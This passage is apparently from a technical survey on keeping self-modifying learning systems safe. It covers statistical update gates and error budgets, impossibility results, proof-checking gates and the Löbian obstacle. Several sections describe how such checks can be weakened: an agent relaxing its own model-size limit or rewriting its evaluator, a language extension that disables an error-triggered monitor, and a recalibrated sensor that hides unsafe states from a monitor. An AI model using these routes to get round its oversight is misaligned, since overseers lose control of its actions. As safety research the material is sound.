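Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use verified monitors to determine how a learning agent may act. While observations fit the model, the agent chooses only among actions proved safe. When observations stop fitting the model, the proof no longer identifies the safe actions. The agent then stops optimizing for efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states where the model is accurate, which is reasonable but comes without a guarantee.

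*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac et al., 2018) describes a safe controller that overrides the learner when the computed safety guarantee requires it or when new observations reduce confidence in that guarantee. In a test, the team introduced a strong disturbance during a quadrotor's flight, and the quadrotor retreated from it safely.

A backup controller often relies on the same model as the main policy, so an alarm about the model casts doubt on the backup too. One solution is to certify the backup for a wider range of environments. In the scalar example, a gain of 1.6 is safe for growth factors of both 1.2 and 2.1. At 1.2, its control cost is about 2.2 times that of the best gain, so it makes sense only as a temporary measure.

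How long the backup has to last depends on the change. A warehouse robot can usually stop and wait, but the pendulum of Lv and colleagues would need active control for more than 15 minutes during its first repair, and a drone might run out of battery. VeRecycle's quick calculation may show that the current policy is still safe enough to continue. If the policy isn't safe enough, and the dynamics have changed in an unknown way, nobody can certify a policy that crosses the affected region until someone has collected enough data there to bound how the system might behave.

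## How much risk builds up when updates are approved by imperfect tests?

When proving a new policy safe would take too long, a developer may approve it because it passed a test. The decision is made by a *gate*, a fixed procedure that accepts or rejects each update before it takes effect. A system with a valid supermartingale certificate can still reach an unsafe state, with a probability that the certificate bounds. An imperfect test adds a second risk, because the gate may approve a policy whose certificate is invalid, and the bound is then no longer guaranteed. The total probability of an accident is at most the sum of the two risks. If the handover condition limits the risk under valid certificates to 1%, and the gate has a 5% chance of ever approving an invalid one, the total is at most 6%.

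The handover condition keeps the 1% from growing with the number of updates, but the gate's errors still accumulate. Suppose the gate has an independent 0.1% chance of approving a bad update each time. Over 1,000 updates, the chance of at least one bad approval is about 63%. A constant error rate, however small, therefore can't support an indefinite-horizon guarantee.

### High-confidence policy improvement

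*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced tests with a user-chosen error rate to reinforcement learning. The user picks a performance floor and an error rate $\delta$. The algorithm then either proposes a new policy or reports that it found none, and the probability that it proposes one below the floor is at most $\delta$.

The algorithm tests the new policy without running it, by reweighting recorded runs of earlier policies. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the actions in a run, that run counts double. It uses a fifth of the data to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it. Choosing and testing on the same data would invalidate the test's error rate, because if 20 bad candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 64% of the time.

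In a standard simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strictest version needed 900 recorded runs to improve the policy, or 400 with a better way of choosing the candidate. A version based on a statistical approximation needed as few as 50, though its error rate can exceed $\delta$. With $\delta$ set to 5%, a bad policy was approved in fewer than 0.6% of trials in this task and in none in the two other tasks.

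Thomas and colleagues also proposed repeating the procedure indefinitely and stated that the chance of at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

### A shrinking error budget

The bound stays finite if later tests have to meet stricter error rates. For example, the $n$-th test could have the error rate

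$$\alpha_n = 0.05 \cdot \frac{6}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

The sum of $1/n^2$ over all $n$ is $\pi^2/6$, so these rates add up to 0.05. The chance of ever approving a bad update is then at most 5%, even if the updates never stop. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses budgets of this kind for systems that modify themselves, and a later agent called SEA builds on its method. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must keep to its error rate given everything that happened before it. Rejected and interrupted tests also use up their share of the budget, since otherwise a system could resubmit an update until it passed by luck.

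The budget makes later tests require more simulated runs. Suppose a gate should reject any policy that crashes in at least 1% of runs, and it approves a policy only if a series of simulated runs contains no crash. The last column below gives the chance of passing for a good policy, one that crashes in 0.1% of runs.

| Test | Permitted error rate | Crash-free runs required | Good policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
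| 1st | 3.0% | 348 | 71% |
| 10th | 0.030% | 806 | 45% |
| 100th | 0.00030% | 1,265 | 28% |
| 1,000th | 0.0000030% | 1,723 | 18% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of tests raises the number of runs by only about 458. A gate that allows a few crashes in a longer series could keep the last column constant, and the series would still lengthen only in proportion to the logarithm of $n$.

If the gate tests for improvement, the size of the gain matters more than the budget. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that a test detects a true gain $\mu$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ if the number of paired comparisons exceeds

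$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\Big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_n)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\Big)^2.$$

To detect a gain of 0.1 with 90% probability, the first test needs about 2,300 comparisons and the hundredth needs about 5,200. Detecting a gain of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many.

The budget is much more restrictive if the data per test can't grow. With at most 512 observations per test and a gain of 0.1, the test that Wu and colleagues used has a 28.7% chance of approving the improvement at a constant 5% error rate. Under a similar shrinking budget, that chance falls to 4.6% by the tenth test, and even the best possible test would have only a 14.6% chance. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the cap on observations per test never rises, the gate accepts only finitely many updates, however long it runs.

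Whether the shrinking budget is worth using depends on what counts as a bad update. In a simulation with 40 rounds of proposals, it reduced the share of runs with at least one non-improving update from about 4% to 0.15%. But nearly all the updates it prevented would have had no effect, and when the possible gains were small, it also cut the number of useful updates per run from 1.30 to 0.32. In another test, accepting updates that looked good on eight samples led to a harmful update in 76.5% of runs. Confirming the updates on fresh data prevented this, with or without the shrinking budget.

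A stronger reason to control errors over the whole sequence is *bio-creep*, in which a medical product can deteriorate through many small changes that each pass their own test. In the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), bio-creep happened regularly under approval policies without error control. Policies with error control limited it and still approved most of the useful changes.

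A gate can also stop progress when little room for improvement remains. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite the prompts and tools around a fixed language model. One of its gates counts the largest permitted change as a loss on every task the agent already solves. With a 10% failure rate, a permitted change of 0.05 and an estimation error of 0.04, this gate can't approve any update once the average score reaches $1 - 0.9 \times 0.05 - 0.04 = 0.915$. Measuring each candidate's actual losses instead raises that ceiling.

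### Scrivens's impossibility theorem

Scrivens, who proposed the ball verifier, argues that some gates can't combine safety with endless progress at all. The theorem concerns a classifier that sees certain features of each proposed update and accepts or rejects it. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$-th proposal if it is unsafe, and $t_n$ the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens wants both

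$$\sum_n \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_n t_n = \infty.$$

The first condition keeps the total risk finite. The second lets the gate go on accepting safe updates forever, which rules out a gate that stays safe by rejecting every update.

The theorem is that no classifier can meet both conditions if two assumptions hold. The first is that $\delta_n$ shrinks at least as fast as $c/n^p$ for some $p > 1$. The budget above satisfies this with $p = 2$. The second is that safe and unsafe updates overlap, meaning that any set of feature values with positive probability under safe updates also has positive probability under unsafe ones.

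The proof is short. Let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be the distributions of the features for safe and unsafe updates, and let $\ell = dP^+/dP^-$ be the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely given features are if the update is safe. If $A_n$ is the set of features that the gate accepts, Hölder's inequality gives, for any $a > 1$,

$$t_n = \int_{A_n} \ell \, dP^- \le \Big(\int \ell^{a}\, dP^-\Big)^{1/a} \Big(\int_{A_n} dP^-\Big)^{1-1/a} = C\,\delta_n^{\,b}, \qquad b = 1 - \frac{1}{a}.$$

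Therefore $t_n \le C c^b / n^{pb}$, and the sum of these terms is finite if $pb > 1$. Choosing $a > p/(p-1)$ ensures this, provided $C$ is finite for that $a$, which the theorem also assumes.

Suppose the features of safe and unsafe updates follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. With $a = 3$, the bound is $t_n \le 2.72\,\delta_n^{2/3}$. Under the 5% budget above, the sum of all $t_n$ is then at most 0.95, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one update in total, on average.

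The theorem doesn't cover every budget with a finite total. The schedule $\delta_n = 1/(n \ln^2 n)$ has a finite sum but shrinks more slowly than $c/n^p$ for any $p > 1$. With this schedule, the best classifier in the bell-curve example would accept infinitely many safe updates, though more and more rarely, while the total risk stayed finite.

Scrivens therefore also calculates how many safe updates a classifier can accept in $N$ steps if the $\delta_n$ add up to $B$:

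$$U^* = N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, and $\Delta$ is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. With $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, the ceiling is about 9 safe updates in 100 steps, 33 in 10,000 and 87 in a million. For a sound verifier, Scrivens gives a figure of 500,000 in a million steps. $B = 1$ is also a lenient budget, and with $B = 0.05$ the classifier's ceiling over a million steps falls to about 8.

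### How far the theorem reaches

Whether safe and unsafe updates overlap depends on what information the gate has. In the scalar example, a gate that reads the gain $k$ directly can accept exactly the values between 0.2 and 2.2, so there is no overlap. If it has only a measurement of $k$ with Gaussian errors, any reading could come from an unsafe gain. The theorem doesn't apply to the ball verifier because the verifier reads all the weights and has a proof that every controller in the ball is safe. So the theorem limits gates that have too little information, whether or not we call them classifiers.

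A gate can also get more information by testing later updates for longer. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because safe and unsafe updates become easier to tell apart as the evidence grows. The crash test above can keep its total risk finite and still accept good policies forever, provided it uses more runs for later updates.

The condition on $\delta_n$ is also stricter than safety requires, because a test can wrongly approve an unsafe update only when one is proposed. If unsafe proposals become rare quickly enough, the total risk is finite even at a constant error rate. About 81% of proposals were unsafe in Scrivens's main simulation, where the proposals were random changes to the weights. A learner that stays close to certified weights should make fewer unsafe proposals.

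The basic theorem assumes that the two distributions never change, which is unlikely for a system that keeps improving. Scrivens extends it to changing distributions, as long as one constant $C$ works at every step. Scrivens states the condition $p > a$ for this extension, but the proof needs only $pb > 1$, which means $p > a/(a-1)$. With $a = 3$, $p$ has to exceed 1.5 instead of 3, so the extension covers more cases than Scrivens claims.

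The gate's measured error rate can also become inaccurate when distributions change. If an agent learns what kinds of update pass, its unsafe updates may come to resemble safe ones. The test data can shift too. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that existing procedures for long sequences of tests control the error rate only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution throughout.

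The figure of 500,000 assumes that the verifier accepts half of all safe proposals. In two tests of the ball verifier, the measured rates were 29% and 35%, which would still give about 300,000. But those rates apply to small updates. Updates as large as those in the main classifier experiments almost never land in the ball, so the verifier would accept fewer than one in a million. Classifiers may do little better, because the measured $\Delta$ in three simulated robots was only 0.06 to 0.09, which lowers the classifiers' ceiling from 87 to less than 2. The count is also a poor measure of progress, since all the accepted updates lie in one small ball.

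A verifier makes no errors only if its assumptions hold, and the ball verifier approved some unsafe controllers when it relied on estimated constants. Scrivens replies that better estimates can remove such errors, whereas a classifier's errors are unavoidable when the distributions overlap. That is an advantage of verifiers, but even a perfect proof depends on the model of the environment.

The two kinds of error also build up differently. If one assumption behind a ball has a 1% chance of being wrong, it adds 1% to the risk however many updates the ball covers. A chain of balls needs new estimates for each ball, so those estimates need their own error budget, with a smaller share for each successive ball.

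### Experiments with classifier gates

Scrivens tested 18 classifier gates on the simulated robot with 240 weights, and none met the two conditions. One, a small neural network trained once on 200 examples, accepted 42% of safe updates and 37% of unsafe ones over 500 steps. When retrained every 50 steps, it rejected every update after step 42. A larger network classified all its training examples correctly, but its error rates $\delta_n$ still added up to 52 in the test, compared with 66 for $t_n$.

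These failures don't test the theorem, which concerns gates that become stricter over time. Most of the gates ran at a roughly constant error rate, and any such gate automatically fails the condition on total risk. The experiments do show how hard it was to recognise a safe controller from its weights. On a simulated running robot, all five classifiers accepted unsafe updates slightly more often than safe ones.

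A comparison with three gates modelled on safe reinforcement learning supports the point about information. All three accepted unsafe updates when they relied on a few short simulated runs. With access to the full safety test, two of them accepted none, but each check then took as much work as the test itself.

### Limiting what the system can become

An error budget gives each test its own share of the allowed error. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows how a single allowance can cover all of a system's updates if the system limits in advance which models it can ever reach.

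The *VC dimension* of a family of models measures its size. It is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, if each model labels points on a line by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most $d$, the family's VC dimension is $d + 1$. An agent that keeps raising $d$ can therefore eventually fit any labels, including random ones.

The main theorem covers all the models an agent could reach by modifying itself. A learning guarantee that holds for every data distribution survives if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension at each step is not enough, because many families with small VC dimensions can together have an infinite one. The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so an agent that exceeds the limit may still learn well on a particular task.

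The resulting gate accepts a modification only if it passes two checks:

- The new family of models lies inside a fixed collection with VC dimension at most $K$, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data.
- The error on the validation data falls by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the gap between measured and true error for every model in the collection at once, and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth accepting.

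With high probability, every accepted modification then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. This probability doesn't fall as modifications accumulate, and the agent can reuse the same validation data, because $\varepsilon$ already covers every model the agent could reach. Certifying a whole region of network weights in advance has the same advantage.

This threshold is hard to meet. Ignoring constant factors, $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{(K + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$ for $n$ validation examples and failure probability $\delta$. With $K = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 10,000 examples give $\varepsilon \approx 0.10$, so the measured error has to fall by more than 20 percentage points. With a million examples, it has to fall by more than 2 points. The gate can also accept only a finite number of modifications. If the error starts at 30%, the best reachable model has an error of 10%, and $\tau$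 is 2 points, it can accept at most ten. Both limits come from requiring improvement. A gate that only requires each update to be safe doesn't have to run out of acceptable updates in this way.

This guarantee concerns average error on independent data from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't replace an invariance certificate. The guarantee also requires a gate that the agent can't weaken. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may gain from relaxing the limit on $K$, because a larger family can fit its data better. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer outside the agent's reach. If an agent may rewrite that layer too, it needs a separate argument that the new gate is as reliable as the old one, because passing the old gate's tests doesn't show this.

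## Can an agent prove that its modified self keeps the guarantee?

An agent that is allowed to rewrite its own gate could try to prove that the new version is safe, but two theorems limit this approach. Rice's theorem implies that no gate can accept every safe modification and reject every unsafe one. Löb's theorem implies that an agent generally can't approve a successor just because the successor will act only on proofs. A fixed gate can still check a separate proof for each change, which is enough for many certificates.

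### No algorithm can judge every program

A controller for the scalar system $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ could apply the safe action $u = -x$ while running an unrelated program $Q$ in the background, one step of $Q$ per control step, and switch to $u = 0$ if $Q$ ever halts. If the system starts at 0.5 and $Q$ halts after 1,000 steps, the state is tiny by then, but it grows by 20% per step after the switch and leaves the safe set about 8,800 steps later. The controller is therefore safe forever exactly when $Q$ runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it runs forever, so no algorithm can decide whether every controller of this kind is safe.

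*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, generalises Turing's result to properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it always produces an output, although an algorithm can count the lines in a program.

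*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this to self-modification. A computable function $\Phi$ takes a program and returns its next version, and the result depends only on what the old program computes. The theorem assumes that $\Phi$ makes at least one safe program unsafe, that a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and that $\Phi$ leaves such a program unsafe. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether $\Phi$ leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time, because whether $\Phi$ leaves a program's status unchanged is itself a property of what the program computes.

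### Do only narrow systems qualify?

The theorem doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's stronger conclusion that, even for a program we know is safe, no algorithm can decide whether it will still be safe after the next modification. The theorem covers unsafe programs as well. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it produces an output for every input, and the modification deletes every output except the one for input 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for all of them, and the undecidable question is whether the program was safe before the modification.

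The conclusion does hold for some other modifications. Suppose the new version searches for and returns the first number at which the old program outputs 0. Even if we know that the old program always produces an output, the new one does so only if such a number exists, and no algorithm can decide that in every case.

The paper also concludes that safety can be certified to persist only if a system's behaviour eventually stops changing, which would make the system "narrow" rather than general. The scalar example is a counterexample, because a learner could alternate between gains of 0.5 and 1.5 forever and $x^2$ would still be a valid certificate that the system never leaves the safe set. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply if the permitted modifications are restricted enough, but says that restricting them sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

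That sacrifice can be small. A learner behind a safety filter can rewrite itself completely, provided that the filter substitutes a safe action whenever the learner does not choose one in time. The learner loses only the actions the filter disallows and the ability to change the filter.

Two other arguments in the paper have similar limits. Supermartingale certificates for each version do combine into a guarantee for the whole sequence if the handover condition holds at every update, although the paper argues that separate certificates never do. The other argument concerns verifiers that observe a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. If the inputs are known in advance, someone can build a sequence of programs that behave correctly on those inputs and are unsafe elsewhere, so every version passes. This is a good reason to distrust a predictable test suite, but it doesn't apply to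 a verifier that reads the program, since a single calculation with $k$ proves the decrease condition for infinitely many states.

Gumbau Mezquita also points out that if a system starts running its new version before verification finishes, it is uncertified until then. The paper's remedy is to halt the system during each check. A controller with an invariance certificate can keep running the old policy instead.

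### Accepting only changes that come with a proof

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe, but checking a given proof is routine. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so even a small program can check a proof that was very hard to find. *Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in 1997, relies on this to let a computer run software from an untrusted source. The supplier attaches a proof that the software obeys the computer's safety rules, and the computer runs the software only if the proof passes the check.

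A gate for self-modification can work the same way. The agent proposes a new policy with a certificate and a proof that the certificate's conditions hold. If the proof is missing or wrong, the gate rejects the change and the old policy stays in place. The agent can use any method to find the proof, including guesswork, because the guarantee depends only on the check.

The disadvantage is that the gate rejects safe changes that lack a proof, and some safe changes can never have one. Let $S$ be the formal system in which the gate accepts proofs, and let $Q$ in the earlier controller be a program that searches for a contradiction in $S$. If $S$ is consistent, $Q$ never halts and the controller is safe. But a proof in $S$ that the controller is safe would also prove that $S$ is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.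 So if $S$ is consistent, the gate rejects this controller even though it is safe.

Nobody would want this controller, and an agent can usually choose modifications that are easy to reason about. A more practical problem is that some useful changes have proofs too long to find or check. Gumbau Mezquita raises this objection to proof-carrying code in general.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design from 2003, applies the idea to an agent that can rewrite all of its own code. Part of the initial program searches for proofs, and the machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to a formal utility function. This function accounts for expected future rewards and computation time. The proof has to show that making the change now is better than continuing to search, given that the search might find a better change later.

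A rewrite can raise expected utility and still be unsafe. Suppose it raises the expected reward by 2 but adds a 1% chance of a crash, which carries a penalty of 100. Expected utility rises by 1, so the Gödel machine accepts the rewrite even if the rewrite breaks a limit on the probability of a crash. To enforce the limit, the designer would have to separately require a proof that every rewrite meets it. The machine can also rewrite its proof searcher, so the proof for one rewrite may have to account for how the new version will evaluate later ones.

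### Gates that can themselves change

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working system that can modify the rules by which it runs programs. Languages with this ability date back to the 1980s, but their programs were notoriously hard to reason about because a program's meaning could change while it ran. Amin argues that the idea is now practical because proof checkers work at scale and language models can propose modifications together with proofs.

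The system is a tower of interpreters, each of which runs the level below. A program can request a change to the interpreter above it, for example to the rule for applying a function to its arguments. The gate between the two levels accepts the change only if the proof assistant Lean has checked a proof that the new language is a *conservative extension* of the old one, which roughly means that everything that worked before still gives the same result.

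One accepted change lets a number act as a function that multiplies its arguments, so `(2 3 4)` evaluates to 24, while `(+ 1 2)` is still 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because `(+ 1 2)` would become 6 and no valid proof could exist. If each version conservatively extends the one before, the latest version also conservatively extends the first, so the guarantee still holds after any number of accepted changes.

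A gate's rule can change too, but only if the gate one level up approves the change. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a stack of supervisors can't solve the verification problem, because each supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and would itself need verifying. Amin's tower avoids this regress by leaving the final check to Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the proofs. The kernel can check proofs about very complex programs without being able to write those programs or find the proofs.

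Proofs are also becoming easier to write, since AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs millions of lines long. But a longer proof doesn't make the model of the environment more accurate or show that the safety requirement is the right one.

Amin's conservative extensions must preserve everything that worked before, but they can still disable a safeguard that relies on an error. In most languages, using a number as a function causes an error. Suppose a faulty controller evaluates `(2 3 4)` to choose its action, and a separate monitor switches to a backup controller whenever an error occurs. In the original language, the backup takes over. If an extension makes `(2 3 4)` multiply the numbers, the faulty controller sends 24 to the motor instead.

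### Löb's theorem

An agent may not always be able to check a separate proof for every change, so it might want to approve a successor once and let it make its own decisions from then on. The natural justification is that the successor will also act only on proofs and that whatever the system $S$ proves is true, but $S$ can't prove the second claim about itself.

Let $\Box\varphi$ be the statement that $S$ proves $\varphi$. To show that its own proofs of $\varphi$ can be relied on, $S$ would have to prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, meaning that $\varphi$ is true if $S$ proves it. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) gives a short proof that no consistent system of this kind can prove this implication for every sentence. Suppose $S$ could, and let $\gamma$ be a sentence that $S$ proves equivalent to $\neg\Box\gamma$, the statement that $S$ does not prove $\gamma$.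 Then $S$ proves $\Box\gamma \to \gamma$, and therefore $\Box\gamma \to \neg\Box\gamma$, which implies $\neg\Box\gamma$. Since $\neg\Box\gamma$ is equivalent to $\gamma$, $S$ has now proved $\gamma$. It can also prove that it has done so, which gives $\Box\gamma$ and contradicts $\neg\Box\gamma$.

*Löb's theorem*, from 1955, shows how little self-trust is possible:

$$\text{If } S \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } S \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

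In other words, $S$ can prove that its proof of $\varphi$ would be reliable only if it can prove $\varphi$ anyway. Suppose that $S$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. The proof has five steps:

1. Construct a sentence $\psi$ for which $S$ proves $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$.
2. If $S$ proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$. If it proves $\Box\psi$ as well, it must prove $\varphi$. $S$ can verify this reasoning, so it proves $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$.
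3. Checking a proof is mechanical, so whenever $S$ proves something, it can also prove that it has done so. Formally, $S$ proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$. Together with the assumption $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, this gives $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
5. By step 1, that last statement is equivalent to $\psi$, so $S$ proves $\psi$. It therefore proves $\Box\psi$ too, and by step 4 it proves $\varphi$.

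### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has proved in $S$ that the action is safe. It is considering replacing itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule. For every action $b$, it knows that

$$\text{the successor takes } b \;\Rightarrow\; \Box\,\text{Safe}(b).$$

To approve the replacement, the agent needs to know that the successor takes $b$ only if $b$ is safe. Inferring this from the successor's rule requires $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b) \to \text{Safe}(b)$. By Löb's theorem, $S$ proves this implication only for actions that it can already prove safe. If $b$ is unsafe, $S$ can't prove the implication without also falsely proving that $b$ is safe. So if any unsafe action is available, the agent can't approve the successor based on that rule alone, and needs another way to show that the successor won't take that action.

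Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. *A simple model of the loebstacle* illustrates it with a toy problem. Each agent in a sequence can continue, quit or explode, and it chooses by searching for proofs about the payoffs, using Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for whole numbers. Ideally, the agents would continue forever, but an agent can't always rely on the next one, even though both use the same system. To rule out an explosion on general grounds, it would have to prove that Peano arithmetic contains no false proof that exploding has a high payoff, which amounts to proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

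The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that led much of the research on this problem, argues that a self-improving agent usually can't avoid the obstacle by working out exactly what its successor will do. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. A self-improving agent therefore has to reason about its successor in abstract terms. The paper studies agents that use formal proofs because proofs are the best available formal model of such reasoning, although real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on them.

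The obstacle also arises when an agent doesn't rewrite itself. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that proves a difficult result and writes it in a notebook. A week later, it can infer from the entry that it once proved the result, but not that the result is true. The list also points out that an agent with a strict safety requirement may prefer to destroy itself, because it can't prove that it will remain safe even if it doesn't change.

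### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker system. Let $S_0$ be Peano arithmetic, and let each $S_{n+1}$ be $S_n$ plus the assumption that whatever $S_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $S_{10}$ can trust a successor that uses $S_9$, which can trust one that uses $S_8$, and so on. After ten replacements, the agent is left with $S_0$ and can't approve another.

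Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue such a sequence forever without the agents' deductive power falling below a chosen level. *Vingean Reflection* explains the weaknesses of both. In the first, called a *waterfall*, an agent can trust its successors but not an exact copy of itself, so it has to keep modifying itself slightly. In the second, called *model polymorphism*, an agent trusts an exact copy, but only for some of its goals. It can trust the copy's future decisions but not a decision it faces now.

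The waterfall also leads to the *procrastination paradox*. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that, in its model, naive ways of letting an agent trust its future versions can make it put off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some point. Each day it proves that a later version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing, and nobody ever presses it.

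An invariance guarantee is less vulnerable to this paradox than a goal is. If an exact, computable model of a system ever becomes unsafe, a finite calculation shows it, and $S$ can reproduce that calculation as a proof. A consistent $S$ therefore can't prove that the system stays safe forever if it doesn't. However, a consistent proof system can wrongly prove that someone will eventually press the button, because no finite calculation refutes this. So a designer who relies on $S$ for invariance proofs in such a model only has to assume that $S$ is consistent. The agent itself still faces the obstacle, because $S$ can't prove its own consistency.

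*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) changes the standard a statement has to meet before an agent can act on it. An agent that builds an assistant to prove theorems can't accept a result just because the assistant has proved it. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed. Weaver's first idea is to let the agent act on "$S$ proves $A$" wherever it could act on $A$. This handles the simplest cases but not, for example, a proof that either $A$ is true or $S$ proves $A$.

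Weaver therefore adds the notion of an *assertible* statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. If $A$ holds, then $A$ is assertible, but the system omits the converse, which would bring back the paradoxes. The extended system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. An agent that may act on $A$ may also act on "$A$ is assertible", so it can use its assistant's results without checking them. Weaver proves that if $S$ is sound, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

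This solves the notebook problem, but a successor that acts on its own is harder, because the agent has to approve all of the successor's future judgements together. Weaver's most practical suggestion is to let the successor prove theorems but not act, which could mean restricting which parts of its own code the agent may rewrite. Weaver also constructs an endless sequence of acting agents. Agent $i$ has to prove that its action makes the goal assertible $\kappa_i$ times over, where each $\kappa_i$ is one more than $\kappa_{i+1}$. No sequence of ordinary natural numbers can decrease forever, so the $\kappa_i$ have no definite values. Weaver calls this solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem has a standard one.

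*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) studies the same problem for knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem needs self-referential sentences, two basic rules of reasoning, and *positive introspection*, the principle that an agent which believes something also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory once they allow self-reference, and avoids this by dropping positive introspection. That may be realistic for people, who don't always know what they know. But a gate that accepts formal proofs can't drop positive introspection, because it corresponds to step 3 in the proof of Löb's theorem. That step holds for standard systems such as Peano arithmetic because anyone can check a proof mechanically.

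### When certificates run into the obstacle

None of these constructions is necessary if a fixed gate checks each new policy's proof line by line, as Weaver's agent checks its assistant's proofs before it has the assertibility rule. It doesn't matter whether the agent reasons correctly or is much smarter than the gate, because the gate never has to predict what the agent will do. The safety argument assumes that $S$ proves no false safety claims, but the human designers make that assumption once, from outside $S$, and don't need to prove it in $S$.

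An agent can even approve successors that will make their own decisions, if they use a more limited test. In the scalar example, suppose a successor can change its gain only to values between 0.2 and 2.2. Simple algebra in $S$ proves that every gain in this range is safe, so the agent can approve the successor and every later successor that uses the same test. A similar argument works for a program that checks neural networks with interval bounds, because the correctness of a particular algorithm is an ordinary theorem. Löb's theorem blocks the general argument only when successors may rely on any proof in $S$.

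The difference matters when the original gate can't inspect later changes. For example, a space probe that builds copies of itself may lose contact with them, so it has to approve each copy along with every change the copy might later make. It can do this if the copies use a test that $S$ can prove correct, but they then have to reject any change the test doesn't cover. If the copies may accept any change with a safety proof in $S$, the probe faces the Löbian obstacle.

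The obstacle also appears when an agent wants to replace the proof checker itself, for example with a faster one it has written. If $S$ must prove that the new checker approves only safe policies, Löb's theorem blocks the change, even if both checkers accept exactly the same statements. The gate could avoid this by using a weaker rule, under which $S$ must prove only that every statement the new checker accepts already has a proof in $S$. This is a claim about two programs, so it doesn't require $S$ to prove its own soundness. Designers who trust $S$ then have the same reason to trust the new checker, and the argument can be repeated for later replacements.

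Like Amin's use of conservative extensions, this rule compares the new version with the old one instead of with the truth. It permits faster or simpler checkers but not ones that can prove more. An agent that needed stronger axioms to prove an improved policy safe would have to get them approved in some other way, for instance by its designers.

### Sensors, motors and the gate's own code

All of this assumes that the gate's code, the sensors and the motors work as modeled. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment. A real agent runs on hardware that is part of the environment, so it may be able to change the equipment its certificate depends on.

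Suppose the scalar controller keeps its gain of 1, but the agent recalibrates the sensor to report only a tenth of the true state. The action is now $u = -0.1x$, which has the same effect as lowering the gain to 0.1. Starting from 0.5, the state again leaves the safe set after eight steps, but the sensor reports only about 0.11. A gate that checks only policy updates misses the change because the policy is the same, and a monitor that uses the same sensor gets a reading well inside the safe set.

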